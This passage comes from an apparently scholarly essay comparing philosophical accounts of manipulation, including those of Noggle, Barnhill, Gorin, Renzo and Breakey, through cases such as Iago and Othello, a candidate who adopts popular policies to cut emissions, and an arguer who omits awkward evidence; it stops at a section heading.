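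Desires should match what the person believes she has most reason to do. In one of Noggle's examples, Satan tempts the fasting Christ by reminding him that he could turn the stones into bread. In another, students of B. F. Skinner, the psychologist known for his work on conditioning, supposedly paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. Neither Satan nor the students need to cause a false belief. Skinner comes to want to move towards the door without thinking that he has any reason to. A person who gives in to temptation knows what would be best but wants something else more, which philosophers call *akrasia*, or weakness of will.

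An emotion can go wrong because it rests on a false belief, as Othello's jealousy does, or because it is the wrong emotion for the occasion. Noggle imagines that Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul. Paul, who dislikes her, tries to make Peter angry when only sadness is called for. Peter need not have any false belief about the picnic.

Emotions also direct attention, an idea he takes from the philosopher Ronald de Sousa. Fear makes you notice the tornado. In one example, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill that her employer may be planning lay-offs, because she is easier to bully when she is anxious. The lay-offs are a real worry, but they have nothing to do with which family to visit.

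On this account, whether influence is manipulative depends on which way the influencer means to move the lever, not on how he moves it. If you describe starving children vividly so that I will give their suffering the weight you think it deserves, you are working on my emotions without manipulating me. A therapist who uses the same kind of conditioning as Skinner's students to help a patient want what the patient already thinks he should want isn't manipulating him either. This is an advantage over definitions that list manipulative techniques, because almost any technique has some innocent use. The account also lets Barnhill explain her two cookie cases, since the smell of cookies is a good reason to buy cookies but a poor reason to buy a house.

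### Whose ideals?

People disagree about how jealous a betrayed husband should be. Noggle doubts that there is an objective standard for fitting emotions, or a procedure for deciding which facts are relevant. He considers basing the ideals on an objective standard, the target's opinion or the influencer's opinion, and chooses the last. On this *influencer-relative standard*, Iago acts manipulatively if he tries to put Othello into a state that Iago himself thinks is wrong for Othello.

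The target's opinion has two drawbacks. An influencer often doesn't know it, and a target can be content with the state that a manipulator puts him in. Noggle adapts an example in which two people at dinner compete for the affection of a third. One is a chemist whose brooding about work annoys the third person. The rival mentions a new finding in chemistry, knowing that it will start the chemist brooding. The chemist may be grateful for the news, but the rival has still manipulated him.

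The main argument for using the influencer's opinion is an analogy with lying. Noggle defines lying as asserting something you do not believe so that someone else will believe it. If I tell you that the train leaves at six when I think it leaves at seven, I have lied, even if the timetable has changed and it does leave at six. A person who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is not lying. Since Noggle regards lying as one form of manipulation, he thinks the other forms should also be judged by the influencer's opinion. He also argues that this standard is practical, because influencers usually know what they think is ideal for the target and so can tell whether they are breaking a rule against manipulation.

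Now suppose that Iago sincerely believes in the adultery and has no doubts about it. The play is not far from this, since Iago says, alone on stage, that he believes Cassio loves Desdemona and finds it likely that she loves him. Suppose he also thinks that a betrayed husband ought to be furious, so he tells Othello everything he has noticed in the most inflammatory terms he can find. Othello ends up with the same false belief and the same rage, and he still kills Desdemona. By the influencer-relative standard, this Iago has not acted manipulatively, because he was trying to give Othello the beliefs and feelings that Iago thought were right.

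Iago avoids manipulating Othello only if he approves of every state he tries to produce in him, including the intermediate ones. If he plants the handkerchief to support a truth he can't prove, he is manipulative, because he is trying to make Othello believe that Desdemona gave it to Cassio, which Iago knows is false. Noggle says in a note that putting someone into a bad state on the way to a good one is still manipulative, though it may sometimes be permissible. Iago also acts manipulatively if he thinks Othello should be angry but not murderous and tries to make him murderous.

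An objective standard depends instead on whether the belief was in fact false and the rage unwarranted. Jason Hanna (2015) defends such a standard. He suggests that manipulation, or at least some of it, is the intentional use of nonrational means that worsen the target's deliberation (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The sincere Iago uses inflammatory language on purpose, and Othello thinks much less clearly as a result, so Iago would probably count as a manipulator on Hanna's account. He might not if he calmly presented honest but misleading evidence, since presenting evidence is not a nonrational means.

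Part of the case for Hanna's view comes from examples in which a sincere influencer still seems manipulative. Noggle accepts that a racist who stirs up racial fears he thinks are justified is not acting manipulatively, and says we should criticise him for his racism instead. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, notes that this verdict may seem counter-intuitive, citing Hanna's discussion of a racist candidate of this kind. It does seem odd to have to find out whether the candidate believes his own speeches before calling them manipulative.

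Hanna also denies that manipulation must involve any guilt, and he would stop classing it with lying. If he is right, the analogy with lying no longer supports Noggle's choice, and the sincere Iago can be a manipulator without being a villain.

But the objective standard has trouble with the reverse case. Suppose Iago thinks Desdemona is faithful and sets out to deceive Othello, but she is actually having an affair. Othello's belief is true and some anger is reasonable, yet Iago seems just as manipulative. Hanna could reply that Othello still deliberates badly because he relies on planted evidence. That reply works for the handkerchief, but not if Iago happens to draw his attention to facts that really do point to the affair. According to the encyclopedia, Barnhill thinks people use the word "manipulation" inconsistently on this question, and these two versions of Iago suggest she is right.

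Noggle's doubts about objective standards are also much more persuasive for emotions than for beliefs. No formula gives the right amount of jealousy, but whether Desdemona slept with Cassio is a matter of fact. One could therefore use an objective standard for beliefs and the influencer's opinion for the rest. Werner points out that Noggle does not discuss this option, perhaps because it would complicate the account.

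Werner reports a different compromise that Noggle proposed in 2018. Noggle suggests that we should use a person's own ideals to judge whether they are guilty of acting manipulatively, but might do better to use objective ideals when choosing a policy, such as whether doctors may steer patients by quoting a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% death rate. This seems sensible, but Werner objects that without a systematic link between the two standards, the word may come to mean different things in ethics and in policy.

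### Influencers with a high opinion of themselves

Werner takes the objection about sincere influencers much further. He imagines a racist school principal who speaks to a student from an oppressed group in an elaborately condescending voice. The principal wants to make her afraid, because he thinks fear suits her place in society. He may also want to stop her thinking clearly, because he believes she ought to obey without thinking. He believes he is moving her towards her ideal condition, so under the influencer-relative standard he does not count as manipulating her.

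Egon, another of Werner's characters, believes that other people are in their ideal state when their beliefs, desires and emotions serve him. He can therefore deceive and frighten them for his own benefit without leading them away from what he thinks is ideal for them. Egon is an extreme case, but Werner argues that ordinary self-serving bias has the same effect on a smaller scale. The more someone's idea of what is good for others suits his own convenience, the less often he acts manipulatively by this standard, though one would expect the opposite.

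Noggle's 1996 paper supports a partial reply. Noggle thinks the general ideals, such as that beliefs should be true and relevant, come with being a rational agent, so Egon cannot choose them. The influencer's opinion matters when we apply these ideals, for instance in deciding which facts are relevant at dinner. If so, Egon manipulates people whenever he tells them something he knows is false, no matter how convenient he finds it for them to believe it. The principal also manipulates the student if he tries to stop her from attending to what he knows is relevant. But the reply does not help with the fear, because the principal sincerely holds an appalling view about when fear is appropriate.

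Paternalists raise the same problem in a milder form. Cohen describes a parent whose small daughter refuses to change out of her pyjamas. The parent tells her that dressing faster than the parent will show she is now "truly a grown up". The parent thinks getting dressed would be good for her, but presumably doesn't think that speed makes her a grown-up. On Noggle's account this is manipulation even if the parent means well, because he judges the belief itself as well as what it leads her to do.

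By this definition, a campaigner who terrifies teenagers about a drug is not manipulating them if he sincerely thinks terror is the right response to it. He would be manipulating them if he privately thought mild caution was enough. So the paternalists who don't count as manipulative are those who are surest they know what others should feel. Marcia Baron, by contrast, thinks that manipulativeness involves arrogance, and that paternalists show it when they presume to know another person's needs better than that person does. Noggle accepts that children who sulk because they honestly believe they deserve more attention aren't being manipulative either, but this is easier to accept for a sulking child than for the campaigner.

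Werner relies most on cases of the opposite kind. One day the principal, out of professional habit, treats the student with respect and helps her learn, though he still thinks she would be better off ignorant. He is leading her away from what he considers her ideal state, so the standard seems to make his help manipulative. This objection is weaker than Werner suggests, because Noggle's manipulator intends to lead the target astray, whereas the principal only knows that he is doing so, much as a dentist knows that the drill will hurt but doesn't drill in order to hurt.

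Noggle also admits that it is hard to tell when anyone is acting manipulatively. If Smith makes Jones angry, we need to know how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, how angry he thinks Jones already is, and what effect he expects his words to have. The audience knows these things about Iago from his soliloquies, which Othello never hears. Noggle concludes that people should examine their own intentions, and that blaming others for manipulation will seldom work well. The philosopher Kate Manne replies that Noggle's standard leaves everyone except the influencer unable to tell when manipulation is happening. He had rejected the target's opinion as the standard because of a very similar problem, that influencers would be unable to tell when they were manipulating.

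Werner thinks that the account gives even influencers too little help. Suppose Iago reforms and wants to know what would be ideal for Othello. He could ask what he would find ideal if he were in Othello's position but otherwise unchanged, which may have little to do with Othello. Or he could ask what he would find ideal if he had all of Othello's values, but then he is more or less using Othello's ideals rather than his own. The account doesn't specify how many of Othello's values he should imagine having. The criticism is fair, though the Golden Rule has the same gap and people still get some use out of it.

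### Barnhill's two additions

Barnhill thinks that Noggle's definition is nearly right but too broad. Her chapter "What Is Manipulation?" (2014), which the encyclopedia quotes, defines manipulation as "directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires, or emotions" so that she falls short of the ideals for belief, desire, or emotion in ways that are typically not in her self-interest, or are likely not to be in the present context. Unlike Noggle, who defines attempts to manipulate, Barnhill defines successful manipulation.

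In an earlier draft, Barnhill explains that she added "directly" to these conditions because of a case in which a father secretly gives his daughter ecstasy so that she will agree to cancel a trip. He knows that her feelings and deliberation will fall short of the ideal, but drugging someone does not seem to Barnhill to be manipulation. She admits that "directly" is imprecise. It has to exclude the drug and include the smell of cookies, although both work through chemicals.

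The condition about self-interest comes from two fictional stories about President George W. Bush. In one, Dick Cheney flatters Bush's image of himself as a man who makes tough decisions, and Bush agrees to invade Iraq. In the other, Karl Rove tells Bush that decisions that look tough will get him re-elected, and Bush agrees to invade for that reason. Barnhill calls only the first case manipulation, even though a president who starts a war to win an election falls far short of the ideals for desire and emotion, and the fictional Rove knows this. Her explanation is that people usually benefit when someone makes them more self-interested.

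She needs the word "typically" because manipulation can benefit its target. A nurse flirts with a stubborn heart patient until he smiles and takes his medicine. Taking it is good for him, but doing what a flirtatious person wants is typically not in one's self-interest. The phrase about the present context covers an adviser who secretly works for the other side. He stirs up competitive malice in his candidate, which would normally help the candidate, knowing that voters will notice it in a debate and be repelled.

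The definition classifies cases as Barnhill wants, but it seems tailored to them, and she calls it cumbersome herself. She also offers a simpler definition, on which manipulating people means making them succumb to a weakness, a trait that tends to make a person fall short of ideals in ways that are not good for that person. This is close to Rudinow's idea of playing on a supposed weakness, but Barnhill says more than he did about what a weakness is. The simpler definition also implies that a friend who inflames your greed until you are greedier than he thinks right may not be manipulating you, as long as greed tends to be good for the greedy person.

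In the draft, the manipulator influences the target "intentionally" and the ideals are the manipulator's own, but the published definition mentions neither intention nor whose ideals apply. Read literally, it is far too broad. When Desdemona pleads for Cassio, she directly influences Othello's emotions, and he becomes more jealous than he should be, which is certainly not in his interest. She meets every condition, but nobody would say that she manipulates him. Barnhill presumably means intentional influence, and Werner gives her chapter as an example of an account that combines a guilty mind with other criteria. But the definition doesn't specify what the influencer has to intend, so it is unclear whether a sincere Iago would qualify.

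### Pressure and weakness of will

Unlike Othello, the doctor's patient may have no faulty mental states. He knows what the drug does, and he is right that the doctor will be upset if he refuses it. The encyclopedia likewise notes that charm offensives, peer pressure, nagging and emotional blackmail do not obviously cause any faulty mental state.

In 1996 Noggle addressed one such tactic. Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and tonight it is Gretel's turn. She wants Lebanese food and he wants Chinese, so he sulks. He hopes that sympathy will make her give his preference more attention than she should. If it does, her pattern of attention is faulty. But Gretel may see that his preference should not decide the matter tonight and give in anyway because she can't bear his sulking.

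Noggle's later *mistake account*, which he defends at length in a 2025 book, covers this version too. According to the encyclopedia, it defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. Trickery leads people to adopt a faulty mental state, while manipulative pressure leads them to choose akratically, against their own judgement of what would be best. Gretel still thinks that she should hold out for Lebanese food, but she gives in because holding out is unpleasant. The nagging teenager's parents are worn out, so they buy a phone that they still think is a bad idea. Noggle had already explained temptation this way, and he now explains unpleasantness similarly. The account therefore identifies something that trickery and pressure have in common, whereas Rudinow's definition joined them with an "or".

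It depends on the claim that manipulative pressure always works through weakness of will. The encyclopedia leaves open whether this claim is convincing, and refers to Cohen's book on the point. The claim is open to doubt. Suppose Gretel decides that a pleasant evening with Chinese food would be better than a miserable one with Lebanese food. She may well be right, and she acts on her own best judgement, so there is no weakness of will. Yet Hansel's sulking has worked as he planned, and many people would still say he manipulated her.

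Noggle could reply that Hansel has manipulated Gretel's situation rather than Gretel, or that he has made a mild threat. But then whether he manipulated her depends on a detail of her reasoning that they may both be unsure of. Hansel probably doesn't care whether she gives in out of weakness or good sense, as long as they have Chinese food. If so, it is hard to say he was trying to make her choose badly. Klenk bases his own definition on this kind of indifference.

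One of Barnhill's cases raises the opposite doubt. At a clearance sale, you and a stranger grab the same ten-dollar coat. He glares at you and tells you to let go or you'll be sorry. You don't think he will hurt you, and you have no good reason to give in, but you let go. This looks like weakness of will under pressure, so it seems to be manipulation on the mistake account. Barnhill thinks it is intimidation, which she regards as distinct from manipulation. Defenders of the account can reply that intimidation is sometimes a crude form of manipulation, and intuitions about this case are probably too weak to settle the matter.

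According to the encyclopedia, Cohen also questions whether mistakes have the right sort of badness to explain why manipulation is bad. People who discover that someone has manipulated them often feel violated, and they seldom feel that way about choosing the wrong restaurant by themselves. Noggle might reply that they feel violated because somebody else caused their mistake on purpose, but then the badness does not come from the mistake alone.

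The mistake account makes it easier to say whose standard counts in cases of pressure. A choice is akratic only if it goes against the chooser's own judgement, so the standard is Gretel's. For beliefs and emotions, whose standard counts is still disputed. Werner observes that the word "mistake" seems neutral about whose perspective matters, though Noggle describes the account as an extension of his earlier one. The sincere Iago leads Othello into a terrible mistake without trying to.

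## The candidate with good arguments: failing to track reasons

Candidate Green is running for President of the United States, and all she wants from the job is to cut greenhouse gas emissions. She knows that she will lose if she campaigns mainly on emissions. So she asks polling experts which issues voters care about most, and decides in advance to adopt whatever policies will help her win, whether or not she supports them. Only her position on emissions stays fixed. She argues persuasively for the popular policies and wins the election. Then she starts cutting emissions aggressively, although most of her voters oppose this.

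In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) tells this story and stipulates that the popular policies are the right ones. People who voted for Green because of her platform therefore acted on good reasons. Green still seems manipulative to Gorin, because she chose the platform only because its popularity would help her get her climate policy through. If he is right, someone can manipulate people using only sound arguments.

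Green leads voters to the right policies without caring whether those policies are right. This makes her nearly the reverse of the sincere Iago, who led Othello into disaster while trying to show him the truth.

### Engaging reason is not enough

Gorin uses this case to argue against what he takes to be the dominant view of manipulation, that it always bypasses or subverts the target's rational capacities, by which he means the abilities to revise beliefs logically, judge options by one's own beliefs and values, adjust those in light of new information, and act on the result. The view fits many examples, but Gorin suspects that a moral assumption also contributes to its appeal. People think of manipulation as wrong and of rational persuasion as harmless or even admirable, so they conclude that nobody can do both at once.

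An influence bypasses these capacities if it does not engage them at all. Brainwashing might work like this, but little everyday manipulation does. Gorin's counterexample is Jones, another presidential candidate, who needs the votes of religious conservatives. Jones quotes Scripture in his speeches although he very much doubts that God exists or that Scripture is true. Some of his listeners conclude that he is like them and vote for him. Jones plausibly manipulated them, but he needed them to reason, and he would not have quoted Scripture if he had thought they could not infer anything from it.

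Jones seems to pose a problem for the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view of manipulation. According to Kamphorst and Kalis (2014), in *Why having one's rationality openly exploited might be considered manipulation*, Dennett (2012) argued in *Erasmus* that influence on a decision is not manipulative as long as the person's rationality is involved. They reply that this is incomplete at best, because many factors implicitly affect which reasons a person endorses, and an influencer can adjust those factors. For example, he can wait until his listener is tired, or have a friend of hers make the argument, while keeping the wording the same.

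Kamphorst and Kalis's reply is about the conditions under which people weigh reasons. Green is a harder case for Dennett because her motives would be the same even if every voter had weighed her arguments calmly and well.

### What it might mean to subvert reason

Someone who accepts the verdict on Jones can say that Jones engaged his listeners' reason in order to misdirect it. On this view, manipulation need not bypass reason, but it must at least subvert it. Gorin considers several possible meanings of "subvert".

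It could mean active interference, which is putting people into a state of mind that stops their rational capacities from working properly. This fits many examples. Suppose you are on your way to a play with a friend who grudgingly agreed to go. He sets off your compulsion to check the stove, and you turn back and miss the play, as he intended. Or suppose officials frighten the public through a compliant media, so a bill that will enrich their backers looks like a security measure. Citizens then give too much weight to safety and don't examine the bill properly.

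In Gorin's counterexample, a doctor creates no such state. Ms Jackson is ninety and has at most six months to live. She insists on an expensive treatment for a lesser ailment because she thinks no treatment is futile if it might improve her health or extend her life. Dr Rasmussin has already decided that scarce resources should go to someone who will live to benefit, but he doesn't want to hurt her by saying so. He tells her, truthfully, that 10% of patients who have the treatment do not survive. She decides that it is too risky and "refuses" it, though he was never going to give it to her. If he had said, just as truthfully, that 90% survive, she would have kept demanding it.

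Gorin says that the doctor took advantage of an existing flaw in her reasoning rather than interfering with it. The distinction is rather fine, since the compulsion to check the stove also existed already and the friend only triggered it. But the next reading of "subvert" covers both cases, so the distinction matters little here.

On that reading, subverting people's rational capacities means stopping those capacities from fulfilling their function, which is to help people achieve their own ends, given what they believe and value. Ms Jackson wants to live as long and be as healthy as she can. By her own standards she should have insisted on the treatment, and the doctor's wording prevented her from seeing this.

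Gorin gives two counterexamples. In the first, severe depression makes it hard for a patient to reach the decision she would endorse on reflection, so her doctor frames the figures in a way that leads her to it. The framing helps the patient achieve her ends, but Gorin thinks the doctor is still manipulating her. Readers who consider manipulation wrong by definition may disagree, because the doctor seems to do nothing wrong. Gorin agrees that the doctor does nothing wrong and concludes that manipulation is sometimes not wrong to any degree.

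The second counterexample involves no bias. After long reflection, Jacques has decided that without God life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to go on living. He believes in God and so wants to live. His cousin James, who will inherit money when Jacques dies, looks for the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to him, hoping that he will accept them and kill himself. Jacques thinks the arguments over carefully, accepts them, and kills himself in keeping with his principles. His reasoning worked just as it should, given his beliefs and values.

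James is clearly wicked, but it is less clear that he manipulates his cousin Jacques. A philosophy lecturer with nothing to gain might have given Jacques the same arguments with the same result, and nobody would accuse her of manipulation. So the verdict must depend on James's motives, and perhaps on whether Jacques knows them. Gorin doesn't say whether Jacques knows what James hopes for. If James had told him, we would probably be less inclined to call it manipulation and more inclined to call it cruelty.

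A defender of the view can also reply that reason has a wider function than Gorin has assumed so far. It should guide people towards what they really have reason to do, not just towards what fits their present beliefs. James gives his cousin Jacques a motivating reason for suicide, but arguably not a justifying one. Perhaps Jacques was wrong to think that a life without God would be meaningless, or that anyone should die over an abstract argument. On this reading, James subverts Jacques's reason by exploiting those mistakes.

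### Reasons as causal levers

The wide reading resembles a definition by Claudia Mills (1995), who wrote about manipulation in politics. Gorin quotes her as saying that manipulators knowingly offer bad reasons disguised as good ones, or faulty arguments disguised as sound ones. James doesn't quite fit this definition, because he never tells Jacques that God's non-existence would be a reason to die. He relies on Jacques already thinking so. Gorin therefore amends the definition to include influencers who exploit a mistake the target is already making.

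Mills also writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". She points out that a bad reason can move people as well as a good one, or better. Gorin replies that the converse is also true, and that it undermines her definition. Manipulators who care only about what works will give good reasons whenever those work best, and then they have no need to disguise bad reasons as good ones.

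Gorin then introduces Green, along with a man who plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. The man doubts you will believe it, so he spends the two months building your trust. He gives you sensible advice and sound arguments, makes true claims that you can easily check, and criticises other people when they lie. Then he has to leave the country for good and never tells the lie. Gorin thinks that if you later read the man's journal, you could reasonably conclude he had been manipulating you the whole time. Yet he helped you form true beliefs and make good choices. You even had good reason to trust him, since he was never going to tell the lie that would have made your trust a mistake.

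One could object that the man was only preparing to manipulate you. "He was setting me up" seems a more accurate complaint than "He manipulated me into following good advice." But he got you to trust him through a plan you would have rejected if you had known about it, so Gorin's description is not unreasonable either.

Gorin thinks Noggle faces a similar objection, because Noggle's manipulator also tries to lead people away from what they have reason to do. The case of the would-be liar doesn't support this objection, since he wants you to have a degree of trust that he considers a mistake, and his unexpected departure doesn't change what he was trying to do. Gorin adds in a note that Noggle overlooks paternalists, who manipulate people into doing what the paternalist thinks is right. That objection also seems too quick, since Noggle's account does cover the well-meaning parent who tricked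 a child into changing out of her pyjamas. Green is a harder case for Noggle, because she could believe every word of her own speeches and think voters ought to believe it too.

Gorin's case is still incomplete, because she stipulates only that the popular policies are right, and people vote for candidates, who also have other policies and priorities. Voters who oppose deep cuts in emissions have elected someone who will make them, so their reasoning did not serve their own ends. To defeat the wide reading, Gorin should add that the climate policy is right too, or at least that it isn't bad enough to outweigh the rest. Then electing Green was the right choice overall. But the voters made it without weighing something they would have thought important, and a defender of the wide reading could say that this is already a way of hindering their reason.

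### What tracking reasons involves

Gorin sketched his own account in a chapter of the same year, *Towards a Theory of Interpersonal Manipulation*, where he tried to separate manipulative uses of good arguments from innocent ones. He later defined manipulation as "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons", a definition the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. On this account, manipulation need not bypass or subvert anyone's rationality.

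A thermometer tracks temperature because its reading would have been different if the temperature had been. Green's platform tracks the polls in this sense, but not the merits of the policies. If the polls had favoured bad policies, she would have argued for those, so her voters ended up with good ones by luck.

An influence can fail to track the target's reasons at different points. The simplest failure occurs when the influencer thinks the target has no good reason to do what he wants her to do. The officials who want the public to accept their bill fail this way, and so does Iago.

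Alternatively, the influencer thinks that the target has good reason to do what he wants, but that isn't why he wants it. The man preparing his lie knows that his advice is good, but he gives it to make you trust him. He would stop if he learned that you were going to believe the lie anyway, whereas someone who was simply trying to advise you would continue. A sincere adviser would also withdraw an argument after noticing a flaw in it, even if it had already convinced you.

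Finally, the influencer may want the target to act on the reasons she has, but use a method unrelated to them. The depressed patient's doctor wants her to decide as she would on reflection, and would drop the idea if it stopped being good for her. But the doctor chooses between saying "90% survive" and "10% die" purely for the effect, and the choice of wording has no bearing on whether the patient should have the treatment.

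It is unclear where Green belongs. She wants people's votes for the sake of the climate. If she thinks the climate is no concern of theirs, she resembles the man with the lie. But she may think that everyone has a strong reason to want lower emissions and that voters are too short-sighted to act on it. In that case she is more like the doctor, and the popular policies are her way of framing the choice.

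A clear advantage of the reason-tracking view is that it covers both pressure and trickery with one criterion, instead of two joined by "or". When the doctor made her patient take a drug by threatening to be upset, her threat had no bearing on whether he needed the drug, just as the malingerer's act had no bearing on whether the police officer ought to take him to hospital. The view also plausibly counts the sincere Iago as manipulative if he picks inflammatory words only because they inflame. If he thinks they show Othello how serious the matter is, he is trying to track reasons but doing it badly.

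The word "deliberately" excludes people who give bad arguments by mistake, but it makes the view harder to apply to Green, who doesn't set out to ignore the merits of her policies but just doesn't consider them. Her failure is deliberate only if the word covers knowingly choosing a platform by a method that ignores merit, even when ignoring merit isn't the aim. Gorin needs this weaker reading, which brings him close to Klenk, who thinks manipulation depends on what manipulators fail to do.

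On the weaker reading, the view may count too many cases as manipulation. A salesman recommends the washing machine that suits you best and gives accurate reasons, but thinks only of his commission. A barrister argues soundly for a client whom she privately dislikes. Both would have argued as readily for something else if someone had paid them to. We don't usually call this manipulation, at least if they stick to good arguments. Perhaps that is because everyone knows that salesmen and barristers are paid to persuade. If so, the trouble with Green might be that she hides what she is doing.

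### Indifference or a hidden agenda?

Suppose Green tells voters in her speeches that she has no strong views on pensions or roads, that she picked these policies because the polls favoured them, and that she wants to be president to cut emissions. She then gives the same arguments for the same policies. Some people vote for her anyway, because they like the policies enough to put up with the rest.

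This Green does not seem to manipulate anyone, though she still chooses her arguments for their effect and is as indifferent to the merits of the pension policy as before. A defender of the reason-tracking view could reply that the announcement gives voters a relevant reason they lacked, so her campaign as a whole now tracks reasons better. That is true, but suppose she makes the announcement only because the polls show that voters reward candour. The polls then determine the whole campaign, including the announcement, and her voters still seem to have little to complain about.

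Suppose instead that Green firmly believes in the popular policies. She would drop any argument for them that she found unsound, and she wants voters to understand why the policies are good. But she conceals that emissions are her first priority and that she will spend most of her time in office on them. Many of her voters would feel used, even though she cares about the quality of her arguments. Comparing her with the candid Green suggests that concealment contributes more to the verdict than indifference does.

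Klenk has a similar case that supports the opposite conclusion. A politician finds that voters care about the environment, gives them good arguments for protecting it, and wins, although she doesn't care about it herself. Noggle's account would count this as manipulation only if the voters broke some rule about how people ought to form their beliefs. The only rule they seem to have broken, Klenk argues, is one against acting on insincere influence. But then manipulating people would mean getting them to break a rule against being manipulated, which is close to circular. Klenk concludes that the relevant rule must be one that the politician breaks.

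As Klenk first describes it, this seems a much weaker example of manipulation than Green's. If the politician protects the environment, her voters get what they voted for, and for the reasons she gave them. Some people would call her a good representative. She hides only her lack of enthusiasm. Klenk later describes her as disgusted by environmental policies and says that the voters might not have chosen her if they had known. That makes the charge of manipulation more convincing, but it does so by giving voters a reason to doubt that she will keep her promises.

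Voters in an election have to assess a candidate's aims, among other things. When Green conceals her priorities, she therefore hides both a fact about her attempt to influence people and a reason that bears on their choice, so we can't use her case to determine which kind of hiding matters. Her case does cast doubt on the idea that indifference to reasons is enough by itself for manipulation, at least when influencers use only good arguments.

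The doubt may not apply to other methods. If a shop that plays slow music to keep customers browsing put up a sign saying so, the music might work just as well. Green's announcement makes such a difference because she relies on arguments, which people can judge for themselves once they know why she is offering them.

### Worse responses, but to which reasons?

Other writers keep the idea that manipulation is hostile to reason by requiring it to make the target respond worse. Under Hanna's definition, mentioned above, manipulators intentionally use nonrational means that harm the target's deliberation. Green uses arguments, and her voters may deliberate rather well, so Hanna has no obvious reason to call her manipulative. He could say that the missing information made their deliberation worse, but omitting something from a speech is an odd example of nonrational means. He can also exclude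 Green's case, since he offers his definition for manipulation "or at least certain types of it".

The encyclopedia describes a more elaborate version by Massimo Renzo (2025), who thinks that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond adequately to their reasons for action, in order to make them fall short. People can fall short by not doing what they have reason to do, or by doing it for the wrong reason. Gorin allows that some manipulation bypasses the target's rational faculties, but Renzo thinks manipulators exploit those faculties instead.

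The clause about the wrong reason is useful when the choice itself may be a good one. Jones may be the best candidate in the race, but people who vote for him because he seems devout are responding to something false. Likewise, the depressed patient makes the right decision because of the way her doctor phrased a number. Whether Renzo can call the doctor a manipulator depends on whether the doctor intends her to reason poorly, or only intends her to decide and accepts the poor reasoning as a side effect. The same question arose about Hansel's sulking.

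Renzo's account gives a more natural result for Green than the reason-tracking view does. If she hides her priorities so that people will vote for her as a champion of pensions, she means them to vote for a wrong reason, but she interferes with nothing if she announces them. However, his account leaves out some cases that Gorin wants to include, such as the man with the planned lie, who intends to mislead you eventually but during the two months helps you respond to your reasons better than you would have alone.

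The encyclopedia objects that all of these accounts leave it unclear which reasons manipulation interferes with: objective or subjective, moral or prudential. James's arguments helped Jacques respond to his subjective reasons, the ones he had in light of his own beliefs, but may have led him away from the objective ones. A coal miner has a prudential reason to oppose Green's climate policy, because it may cost him his job, and perhaps a moral reason to support it. If Green tricks him into voting for her, he responds better to the moral reason and worse to the prudential one.

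Gorin relies on objective reasons when he stipulates that the popular policies are correct. But a failure to track reasons can only be deliberate if the influencer is aware of it, so his view must depend on what the influencer believes the target's reasons are. If the sincere racist candidate thinks his speeches show people a real danger, he isn't deliberately failing to track their reasons, even though the danger doesn't exist and so gives them no reasons. Gorin's view therefore implies, as Noggle's did, that the candidate isn't manipulating them. Gorin could avoid this by requiring only that the process fail to track the reasons people really have, but then he would have to count people who are sincerely mistaken about those reasons as manipulators.

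### Leaving out the misleading evidence

In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) describes an arguer, Anna, who seems to care about reasons and tells no lies. She is discussing the ethics of abortion with Bob and defends a strongly pro-choice view. She knows facts about fetal development that Bob would probably take as evidence against her view. She thinks he would be wrong to draw that conclusion, so she deliberately doesn't mention them.

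Breakey calls this *rational manipulation* and defines it by five conditions. The influencer aims to persuade the target of a claim, and she sincerely thinks it is true and justified. She knows of some accurate information that the target might take as important evidence against it. She deliberately leaves that information out because she fears it would mislead him. And he has no compelling reason to expect the omission.

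Under these conditions, much ordinary selectiveness is not manipulation. Anna need not search her memory for awkward facts. She may put her best points first, and if she has only five minutes, she may leave out the awkward facts to make room for what she thinks are the strongest arguments. She is also not manipulating Bob if she omits them only to keep the discussion on track, with no thought of winning. But she is manipulating him if they talk for hours and she still avoids the facts for fear of their effect, or if she puts them in the small print so that he will miss them.

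Anna is a hard case for accounts that depend on the influencer's view of the target's reasons. She believes she is protecting Bob from an error and isn't trying to lead him astray, so Noggle would have difficulty calling her manipulative. Unlike Green, she cares about the merits of her case. A defender of the reason-tracking view might say that she resembles the paternalistic doctor, because she decides what to leave out by predicting its effect on Bob. But she predicts that effect to keep his beliefs in line with the reasons as she sees them, which seems like a way of tracking those reasons.

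Breakey's own argument that Anna is manipulating Bob starts from dictionary definitions, such as controlling someone by artful or insidious means. These definitions are not a very secure basis, since an artful teacher also controls what her pupils learn and when. He argues more persuasively that Anna's method depends on Bob not knowing about it. People find an arguer more convincing if she seems frank and fully informed, and Anna benefits from that impression while withholding what Bob would most like to hear. Breakey says that her conduct fails a "sunlight test", because it could not work if Bob understood it and consented to it.

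For the same reason, he thinks rational manipulation can't occur where people should expect one-sidedness. Salespeople and politicians are known to have the job of making a case. In a quarrel, nobody expects the other side to help. Judges tell jurors that certain evidence, such as a defendant's past misconduct, may be kept from them. A scientist need not bring up conspiracy theories, since anyone who wanted to discuss them should have gone to someone else.

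Breakey lists politicians among advocates, which seems to help Green. Voters know that candidates present their policies in the best light and leave out the points against those policies. But voters may not expect a candidate to campaign on one set of policies to advance another, and Breakey thinks that wrongful manipulation can still occur when expectations are unclear. Even if Green thought it was obvious that she was only an advocate for a popular programme, that would not be enough to clear her if her voters thought she believed in it.

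Anna could avoid the charge by telling Bob that she is leaving out some facts because she thinks they would mislead him. He could then ask what they are, or look them up. Her arguments would be just as good, though he might find them less convincing.

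## The open guilt trip: is concealment necessary?

Barnhill says in her 2014 chapter that manipulation by guilt trip can be perfectly obvious. In her example, Janice has booked a holiday in New York City, which her father, Mike, thinks is too dangerous. Over a weekend together, he tells her repeatedly that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and he thinks she should. It works, and she cancels the trip.

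Mike isn't manipulating Janice by Noggle's influencer-relative standard, since he thinks her guilt is appropriate. Klenk uses the case to argue against a different view, that manipulation must be hidden. He suggests that Janice may know why Mike is putting on such a show, and that Mike may even admit it. She would probably still cancel, especially if his fear is real. In that version, she knows that he is influencing her, how, what he wants and why, so it is hard to see what he could be hiding.

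### Why concealment seems essential

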